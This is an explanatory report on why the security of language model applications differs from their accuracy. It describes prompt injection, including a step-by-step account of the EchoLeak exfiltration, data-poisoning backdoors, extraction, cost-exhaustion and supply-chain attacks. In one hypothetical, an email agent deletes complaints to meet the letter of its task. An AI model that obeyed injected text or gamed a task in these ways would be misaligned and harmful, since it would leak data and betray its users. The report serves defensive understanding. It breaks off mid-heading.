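# Security of AI systems against attack, as a requirement separate from accuracy

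## What does it mean for an AI application to be accurate, and what does it mean for it to be secure?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the answer. It may show the answer to a customer, store it in a database or send it as an email. Companies use these applications to answer customers, search their own files, write code and handle correspondence.

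Two demands on such software are easy to run together, because a failure of either one looks from outside as if the AI simply got something wrong. Accuracy concerns whether the answers are correct. Security concerns whether somebody can make the application leak, misbehave or stop working on purpose. An application can meet one demand and fail the other. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places accuracy and security under separate headings, and it names "inaccurate but secure" systems among the kinds that nobody should want. (NIST is now revising the framework.)

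### The parts of a language model application

A company's email assistant might read incoming mail, search internal documents, and draft or send replies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar email and calendar assistant that can summarise the state of a project from recent messages, or search the user's mail for information a sender has requested and reply with it. Six parts of such an assistant are worth distinguishing, and different people control them.

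| Part | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | Standing text that sets out the assistant's job, tone and limits | The developers |
| User request | "Draft a reply to this customer" | The employee |
| Retrieved documents | The incoming message, older mail, policies, price lists | Partly the company, partly anyone who can send it an email |
| Model | The program that writes the reply and proposes actions | Often an outside supplier |
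| Tools | Functions that search, attach and send | The developers |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes and folders the tools can open, and to whom they can send | The company's administrators |

When the employee asks for a reply, the software first looks for useful background. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The software has already turned every message and attachment into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the new request, picks out the few stored items whose numbers are closest, and puts those items before the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model then receives one long text containing the developer instructions, the retrieved items, the incoming email and the employee's request, and writes a continuation.

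*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) explains that the model returns either text or a request to use a tool. The surrounding software carries out the request, so the model never opens the mailbox itself. The paper also points out that what the assistant does next depends on all of the combined text, which includes text written by a stranger as well as the employee's request.

An AI application is an agent if its model's output triggers actions such as sending mail or running code. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with. Tools and permissions largely determine how much damage a bad output can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*,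 observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They therefore study the whole deployed system, including the model, its stored memories and its human operators.

### Two failures

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The company's policy doesn't mention opened goods, but the assistant replies that customers may return them within sixty days for a full refund. The reply is fluent and resembles the rules of many shops, but the company has no such rule. The customer asked an honest question and the employee asked for an honest reply, so the error didn't come from an attack.

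On another day, the assistant receives an email from a stranger who has no account with the company and no access to its files, and can only send it email. The message contains text that the model follows as if the employee had written it, which security researchers call prompt injection. While preparing its reply, the assistant finds next year's confidential price list among the internal documents, attaches it and sends it to the stranger. The covering note thanks the stranger for writing, says that next year's price list is attached, and adds that the new prices apply from January. All of this is true, so a reviewer who checked the note against the company's records would find no mistake.

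Bhatt and colleagues analyse a leak of this kind, in which an attacker who can only send mail obtains private data from the recipient's mailbox. They consider an assistant that sends replies by itself and one that shows each draft to the employee first. In their account the leak can succeed with either assistant, because the employee may see nothing wrong with the draft and approve it.

Someone can also ask for the same information honestly. The employee's manager might ask for a revenue figure, and then supplying it is the right thing to do. The request and the correct answer are the same in both cases, and only the person asking is different.

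A reply is accurate if it matches the facts, so the accuracy of the price list doesn't depend on who reads it. Whether the assistant should have sent the list depends on who receives it and whose wishes the software was carrying out, neither of which can be determined from the reply's wording. A test that scores replies only for truth will therefore pass a reply that leaks the price list, even if the test is given more or harder questions.

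### Accuracy, hallucination and robustness

NIST defines accuracy as how close results come to the true values, or to the values accepted as true, a definition it takes from an international technical specification. It adds that testers should measure accuracy on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. For a language model application, accuracy therefore means how often outputs are correct on the inputs its owners expect. To measure it for the email assistant, a tester could collect ordinary customer messages, let the assistant draft replies, and count those with no factual errors.

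A hallucination is a plausible but false output that no attacker caused. The sixty-day refund rule is an example. The definition excludes outputs caused by an attacker because a stranger could deliberately make the application produce the same false sentence, which would then be the result of an attack.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working under errors, faults and unusual inputs, hostile or not. A robust email assistant still produces a usable draft when a customer writes in broken English, an attachment is corrupt or the document search is briefly down. NIST also applies the term to settings that nobody planned for, where the system should at least limit harm to people.

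Specialists also use "robustness" more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that the field often uses the word for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy. A claim that a product is "robust" may therefore refer to typing errors, to attackers or to both, and a buyer has to ask which. In the broad sense, robustness overlaps with security but doesn't cover all of it. When the assistant sent the price list, for example, it had no fault to cope with, since the search worked, the attachment opened and the mail arrived.

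### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security is how well a system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against attackers. These three criteria were standard in information security long before language models existed, and NIST also applies them to AI. It regards an AI system as secure if the system can maintain all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

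Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people who have a right to it. The assistant broke confidentiality by sending the price list. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also include user data, developer instructions, passwords and other credentials, and the model's training data among the things such an assistant could give away. Confidentiality can also fail without an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues note that information can leak during routine work such as drafting emails. An employee who asks for a summary might receive a passage from a personnel file that she has no right to read. An attacker could exploit the same weakness deliberately.

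Integrity, in its classical sense, means that nobody has tampered with the data or the way the system works. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on integrity as one that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. In the example, an outsider might get the assistant to give customers the outsider's bank account number when they ask where to send a payment. This attack exploits customers' trust in the assistant without extracting any secrets from the company.

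Availability means that legitimate users get timely and consistent access. Somebody who floods the company's inbox with very long messages can overload the assistant so that employees wait an hour for a draft. If the company pays its model supplier by use, the flood also increases the bill. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list such "denial-of-wallet" attacks under availability.

Loss of availability can be hard to recognise. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a generative system under heavy load often switches to a smaller model or stops retrieving documents, and keeps answering without showing an error message. If the email assistant stopped retrieving documents, it would write replies about refunds without checking the refund policy. Staff would notice worse answers and probably blame the model, when the actual cause was an overload, possibly a deliberate one.

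Vassilev and colleagues replace the older term "confidentiality" with "privacy compromise" and add misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. An employee who gets the email assistant to write threatening letters has not stolen data, altered it or slowed anyone down, so the three classical terms fit the case poorly.

### Why integrity is where the two requirements touch

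Confidentiality is clearly separate from accuracy, since a leak can consist entirely of true statements. Integrity is much less clearly separate, because an integrity attack often gives the user a false answer, just as a hallucination does.

Some definitions of integrity cover both accuracy and security. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define it as preserving the correctness of model behaviour, retrieved context, outputs and logs, among other things. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) includes preventing incorrect or unreliable responses in its definition, as well as preventing tampering. Read literally, both definitions make the invented refund rule an integrity failure, and hence a security failure, although nobody attacked the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides integrity into four kinds, covering the model, its outputs,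 the origin of its data and the stability of its behaviour. It illustrates output integrity with another case that involved no attacker, the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

Other sources distinguish security from accuracy by the cause of the failure. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can make a system fail without hostile use, giving inaccuracy as an example, but they leave such flaws out of their catalogue. In a presentation of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev describes integrity violations as "Cause incorrect model output". A hallucination is also incorrect output, but in an integrity attack an attacker has caused the error.

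It seems better to sort false outputs by cause, and to keep the word "security" for protection against people, because the company has to respond differently to each cause. If an assistant gives a customer a false refund rule that the model made up, the policy file is sound and the fault lies in how the assistant produces answers. If an outsider added the rule to the policy file, the assistant may have reported the file's contents accurately, and the company urgently needs to find out who got into the file and what else they changed. The broad definition hides this difference by calling both cases integrity failures. It does have some merit, since a customer who relies on the false rule loses the same money either way, and an investigator can't tell from the sentence alone which of the two happened.

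This line is harder to draw when a model misbehaves without having been compromised. NIST lists three groups of security risk in its request for information on agents. Two are attacks on the system and backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model). The third is uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. An email assistant told to clear the inbox might delete unanswered complaints. That isn't a hallucination, since the assistant has asserted nothing false, and it isn't an attack. It is a security failure only if security covers any threat to those three properties, whatever its source.

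### Threat models, trust boundaries and residual risk

Security depends on who is attacking and what they are trying to do, so assessing it requires a threat model, which is a written statement of who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven types of attacker. One controls outside content that the application will later read, like the stranger with the email. Another is an insider with access to logs, stored data and settings. An assistant that resists the stranger well may still be highly vulnerable to the insider.

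A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not trust each other equally. The email assistant has one where outside mail enters the model's input and another where a reply leaves the company. In the price list leak, a stranger's request came in across the first boundary and a confidential file went out across the second.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen measures are in place. The company in the example will always have some, because its assistant has to respond to mail from strangers to serve customers, and any stranger could be an attacker.

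## How can someone attack a language model application?

In the price list example, a stranger who could only send email got the company's assistant to act on their behalf. This was possible because the model receives the instructions, request and email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. The developers intend their instructions as orders and the email as material to read, but no mechanism inside the model enforces that distinction.

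### Instructions and data in one sequence

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises organisations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. David C traces prompt injection to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary separated the two.

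One example is software for recruiters that prompts a language model to score each candidate's CV against the requirements for a job. A candidate has hidden a line in her CV that instructs the model to approve her for interview. A human reader who noticed the line would recognise an attempt to cheat, but the model only continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation may now be an approval. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system and instead puts her instruction in content the model reads.

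Many security professionals compare this with SQL injection, an older and better understood attack. Programs use SQL, a language, to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up orders by customer name, and builds its command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, and might then read or change everything stored there. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database engine never interprets that value as a command.

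Parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction. Researchers train models to give priority to instructions, and they mark untrusted text so that a model can recognise it. In his view, these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so they can make attacks less likely to succeed but may never stop them all.

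David C prefers to compare the language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with extensive permissions that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The email assistant did this when it opened an internal folder for a stranger. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks they can't repair this one. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get the model to read their text may be able to use its tools. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for an application whose owners can't tolerate the remaining risk.

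This argument rests on how current models work, and David C says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Google's engineers have reached a similar position. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. The admission carries some weight because Google sells an assistant that reads users' mail and documents, which gives it a commercial reason to say the opposite.

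### Who attacks, and across which boundary

Prompt injection is only one of the ways to attack a language model application. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, map the others. They study models that companies rent as a cloud service, and divide such a service into five layers. For the email assistant, the layers would be:

1. Model supply, which covers the training data, the model itself and the files and libraries that others contributed to it.
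2. The inference runtime, meaning the machines that run the model, usually for many customers at once.
3. The interface, which checks who is calling, limits their use and bills them.
4. Context assembly, where the developers' code combines instructions, request and retrieved documents.
5. Output, which covers the reply and any action the tools carry out.

The provider usually runs the first three layers and the developers run the fourth. Zhou and colleagues place five trust boundaries in this structure. The first separates callers from the interface, and the second separates customers who share the same machines. The third separates developer instructions, the user's request and outside content within the model's input. The other two separate the customer from the provider and the provider from its suppliers. Zhou and colleagues observe that current models have no point at which anyone could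 enforce the third boundary, which agrees with David C's account.

They then distinguish six classes of attacker by what each can reach.

| Attacker | What they can reach | Boundary they cross | What the victim may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The text interface | Caller and interface; within the input | Developer instructions, training data, computing time |
| Customer who trains the model further | Training examples uploaded to the provider | Caller and interface | The model's refusal of harmful requests |
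| Author of outside content | Emails, web pages and documents that the application reads | Within the input | Private data, correct answers, money |
| Observer of timing or traffic | Response times on shared machines, sizes of encrypted messages | Between customers; caller and interface | Other people's requests and answers |
| Provider or reseller | Everything the customer sends, and the service's settings | Customer and provider | Private data, or the model the customer paid for |
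| Supplier | Training data, model files, software libraries | Provider and supplier | Control over the model or the machine it runs on |

Their six security goals extend the classical three. They split confidentiality between the owner's secrets (the model and the developer instructions) and users' data. Behavioural integrity means that the model follows the provider's policy and ranks the developer's and user's instructions correctly. Availability includes bounded cost, and accountability means that people can trace outputs to their source and audit the system's behaviour. The sixth goal, service integrity, is needed because customers rent the model. The outputs must match those of the contracted model within an agreed tolerance, the bill must match the tokens the service actually consumed, and the files the service loads must not run undeclared code.

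To see where research effort has gone, Zhou and colleagues searched four academic databases for work up to June 2026. They narrowed 2,316 records to 91 relevant studies and added 29 through citations and targeted searches. Of these 120 studies, 52 are on attacks, 50 are on defences and 18 are measurement studies. They excluded work on hallucination that didn't involve an adversary.

Behavioural integrity, which covers prompt injection, appears in 44.2 percent of the studies. Service integrity, availability and accountability together appear in 13.3 percent, and none of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost. Researchers tested 64.3 percent of the attacks and measurements on services that real customers use, but only 30.0 percent of the defences. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that many published attacks work against commercial products, but much less confident that the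 published defences protect them.

Part of this gap probably exists because anyone with an account can try an attack on a commercial service, whereas 30 of the 50 defences work only if the provider builds them in. The percentages also depend on which studies were selected. For behavioural integrity, where the literature is largest, Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies, and they caution that their figures describe this collection alone.

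### Prompt injection by users and by strangers

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a visitor to a shop's chat assistant types text that overrides the shop's instructions, and might get the assistant to reveal those instructions or do work the shop never meant to pay for. Writers often call this a jailbreak, as SecurityWeek does in its coverage of Google's research. Zhou and colleagues use "jailbreak" for an attack that breaks the provider's policy on what the model may produce, and "direct prompt injection" for one that overrides the developer's instructions, though one message can do both.

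How much a user gains by hijacking an application depends on the application's permissions. An employee who hijacks her own email assistant gains no new access if its tools can open only the folders she can already open. If the developers gave the tools wider access than she has, she can use the assistant to get around the company's access rules.

Indirect prompt injection is usually more serious than direct injection, because the attacker uses somebody else's access. The attacker only needs to place content where the application will read it, such as in an email, a shared document or a web page. The victim's permissions then determine what the attacker can take.

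### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the vulnerability privately to Microsoft. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. The attacker has no account with the victim's organisation and can't put questions to Copilot, but can send an employee an email. Copilot can read whatever that employee can read. The attack then crosses five boundaries:

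1. From outside into the mailbox. The attacker sends a message with no malicious attachment. The mail system accepts it, as it accepts most mail from strangers.
2. From the mailbox into the model's input. Some time later the employee asks Copilot a work question, and the software retrieves the stranger's email along with internal documents. Microsoft had a filter for detecting injected instructions, but it let this email through because the text resembled normal business correspondence.
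3. From data to instruction. The model follows the email and picks out sensitive details from the internal material beside it.
4. From the model to the employee's screen. Copilot's answer contains an outside web address with the sensitive details built into it. A second filter, which should have removed outside links, misses this one.
5. From the screen to the attacker. The program that displays the answer contacts the address automatically. A rule restricts it to approved destinations, but one of the approved Microsoft services relays the request, and the details arrive at the attacker's server.

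Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never clicks on anything, though she does have to use Copilot after the email arrives.

Copilot could not send email by itself. In the price list example, the data left through a tool that the developers had provided for sending, but here it left when the display program loaded web content. A security review that listed only the assistant's tools would have missed this route.

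Only the third of the five crossings depends on the nature of language models. The fourth and fifth exploited mistakes in conventional software, which Microsoft could correct without changing how models read text. It completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the public announcement followed on 11 June. Researchers have done little work on attacks that combine weaknesses in this way. Only 7 of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded involve more than one layer of the service.

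Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability record, classifies it as injection, a broad category that also contains SQL injection. This classification follows the comparison that David C considers dangerous.

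EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation status as "none" three days after the announcement. The demonstration proved that the attack could work against a widely used commercial product, Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral say more than 10,000 businesses were using by mid-2024.

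A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, an OpenAI agent within ChatGPT that searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. A planted email could make the agent find private messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its employees' computers and browsers might see no sign of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, and this case, too, has no known victims.

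### Poisoned training data

Some attackers act before the application exists. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training data, or in a document store that the application searches, so that the system later misbehaves. Model developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker may plant a backdoor there that takes effect only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so the usual evaluations can miss the backdoor.

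Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, to poison a model. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison under this assumption. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share.

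Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

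Training on the poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase, which is an attack on availability. The team measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of that text, as previously assumed, it would have taken 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

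Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The second tested fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models to comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to application developers, because a company that fine-tunes a model may rely on examples from outside contractors.

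Souly and colleagues chose simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they are easy to measure. A subtler backdoor, such as one that makes an agent leak files in a particular situation, might need more documents. Additional training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Suppliers also train a new model in a second stage to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives the second. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their work removes one reason for thinking large models are safe, that a huge training set dilutes the poison, but it doesn't establish that someone could backdoor a commercial product with 250 web pages.

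### Extracting data and models

An ordinary customer can also use a model's answers to recover information that its owner meant to keep secret. Carlini and others reconstructed one layer of OpenAI production models for less than 20 dollars, according to Zhou and colleagues. The attack used an interface that returned the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the text. Providers later restricted such features. Copying a whole model's abilities is harder. Researchers who trained cheaper models on a stronger model's answers found that the copies mostly reproduced its style and seldom its factual knowledge.

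Training data can leak the same way. In one attack, ChatGPT reproduced passages of its training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Zhou and colleagues judge that companies' fine-tuning data is at greater risk than the web text used in the first stage of training, because fine-tuning sets are small and contain many duplicates. If an application searches a private document store, a user may also induce it to output those documents.

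Attackers can also learn about private conversations from the timing and size of responses, without reading them. Providers keep partial results from earlier requests so that later requests with the same opening run faster. If a provider shares these results across customers, one customer can test guesses about another's request by timing the responses. Gu and others audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected such caching at 8 of them, 7 of which shared it across users. Weiss and others reconstructed 29 percent of commercial assistants' responses, and inferred the topic of 55 percent, using only the sizes of the encrypted messages.

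The provider may fail to deliver what the customer bought. Gao and others tested 31 services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the models Meta had released. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider might have compressed the model to run it more cheaply without considering the effect on its outputs. A customer who sees only individual answers can't detect the change.

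### Exhausting resources

Besides flooding an application with messages, an attacker can make each request more expensive by prompting the model to write until it reaches its length limit. Providers usually charge by the token, so the application's developer may have to pay for the extra output.

Outsiders can also make an application use more computation by planting material in documents it retrieves. In an experiment called OverThink, researchers did this, and the models produced much longer chains of reasoning before answering. Zhou and colleagues report slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. The answers stayed the same, so the models would have scored as usual on an accuracy test while the owner paid for many times the normal amount of computation.

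### Flaws in the ordinary software

A language model application also contains a great deal of conventional code, which an attacker may be able to exploit without influencing how the model reads a text. In July 2026 researchers at Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The model had no reason to refuse, because it received a legitimate task through the normal route. Programmers can completely fix a missing check like this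 one, unlike the model's susceptibility to being confused by text.

An attacker can enter a language model application through a supplier, as the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 shows. LiteLLM is a software package that applications use to send requests to many model providers through one interface. Developers download it from PyPI, the public index of packages for the Python programming language. On 24 March, someone uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

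OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory, attributes the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases. Trivy exposed a token, a kind of password, that allowed its holder to publish new versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attacker uploaded the packages straight to PyPI and bypassed the project's release process. The public source code remained clean, so customers could not have found the attack by inspecting it.

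The altered LiteLLM package searched the machine for passwords, cloud access keys, database credentials and cryptocurrency keys, and sent them to an outside server. It also installed a program disguised as a system service, which could fetch further instructions. OSV advised anyone who had run the package to assume that every credential it could reach might have leaked, and to replace them all. Machines that run LiteLLM are likely to hold valuable keys because it connects applications to model providers.

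Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, taken from PyPI's public download data. PyPI's figures seem the safer basis for a response, because PyPI operates the index and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM itself told customers to check installations made over a window of more than five hours. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, since an automated system may download the same package many times.

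The malware spread quickly because many developers let their software fetch the newest version of a package automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations worked this way. Other developers pin a version, meaning they name the exact release they want. LiteLLM's developers had done this in their official container image, so customers who ran it were not affected. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which allowed the bad releases, so a company could have received the malware without choosing to use LiteLLM.

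Model files can carry malicious code too. Zhou and colleagues report that one scan of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, found 91 models that ran malicious code when loaded. They also found that none of the defences they collected addresses attackers in the supply chain.

### What criminals are known to do

The LiteLLM attack was a real attempt to steal credentials. Datadog Security Labs places it in a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and several other software suppliers, and which compromised a telephony package, telnyx, three days after LiteLLM. The attackers used conventional methods of theft and did not need to deceive a language model. LiteLLM was valuable to them because of where companies install it.

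Criminals also bypass the restrictions on models so they can use them to help commit other crimes. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. The sellers had either jailbroken commercial models or used unrestricted ones. The victims are mostly the people the buyers then attack, and the sellers don't need to break into anyone's email assistant.

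There is less evidence of criminal prompt injection. Google searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text aimed at AI systems and found that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers, who mostly found individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages contained commands for an AI assistant to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, but Google thought these crude attempts were unlikely to succeed.

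According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several websites, which suggested shared tools rather than isolated experiments. Like Google, Forcepoint found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for use against AI agents, according to Underhill's (2026) *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

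Google's search also covered only some of the places where an injection can appear. It used a public web archive, which contains no private email, and EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both reached their targets through private email. A victim of an attack like ShadowLeak might have no record of the theft on its own computers. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious traces.

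## How does an attack differ from a hallucination?

Every attack described so far involved a person who wanted something from the application or its users. A hallucination happens without an attacker, as a result of how developers train and grade language models. Researchers have explained part of the cause in mathematical detail.

### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

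Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that a pretrained model should produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

The proof compares writing true statements with a task that looks easier, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half of them random but plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of possible errors, count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then:

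error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ is the gap between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

A model can make two kinds of sorting error. It may give a false statement a probability above the cut-off of 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. The model may also give true statements too little probability. If a tenth of the training text lies below the cut-off, a model with a small δ also places about a tenth of its output there. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that output, so nearly all the rest is false.

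When a model is asked for a person's birthday in a fixed format, it can give 364 wrong dates or two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid replies to errors (V/E) is therefore about half a percent. If the date never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for distinguishing the right date from the wrong ones, and it will write wrong dates.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20 percent of birthday facts do, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The full bound subtracts corrections that, leaving δ aside, come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples but more than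 90 points with ten thousand. The bound is therefore useful only for very large training sets.

Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals occur often. References to books and articles fit the theory less well, since they also tend to occur repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply be a worse way to store such facts than a database. Letter counting is their clearer example of an unsuitable model. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, but a related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts correctly by spelling the word out step by step before answering.

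### Why later training leaves some hallucinations in place

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is 30 percent sure of an answer, guessing earns an expected 0.3 points and abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

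*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. The o4-mini model scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

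The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent confident. To test how scoring affects the choice of a safeguard, they asked four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. It cut wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28 percent to 9 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models would have scored higher at penalties of three and nine points by never answering.

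The theory has limits. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote. The 2026 version reports that later experiments largely confirm the link with facts seen once, but this is the paper's own assessment of the follow-up work. The bound also depends on δ being small, and training after pretraining can make δ large, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a commercial product's hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom attach a scoring rule to their questions.

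Hallucination is still not inevitable, because a model can abstain from answering, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 50 questions to test a system that enforced abstention on three older OpenAI models. Hallucination fell to between 0 and 4 percent, but two of the three models also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered.

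### A false promise with no attacker, and one with

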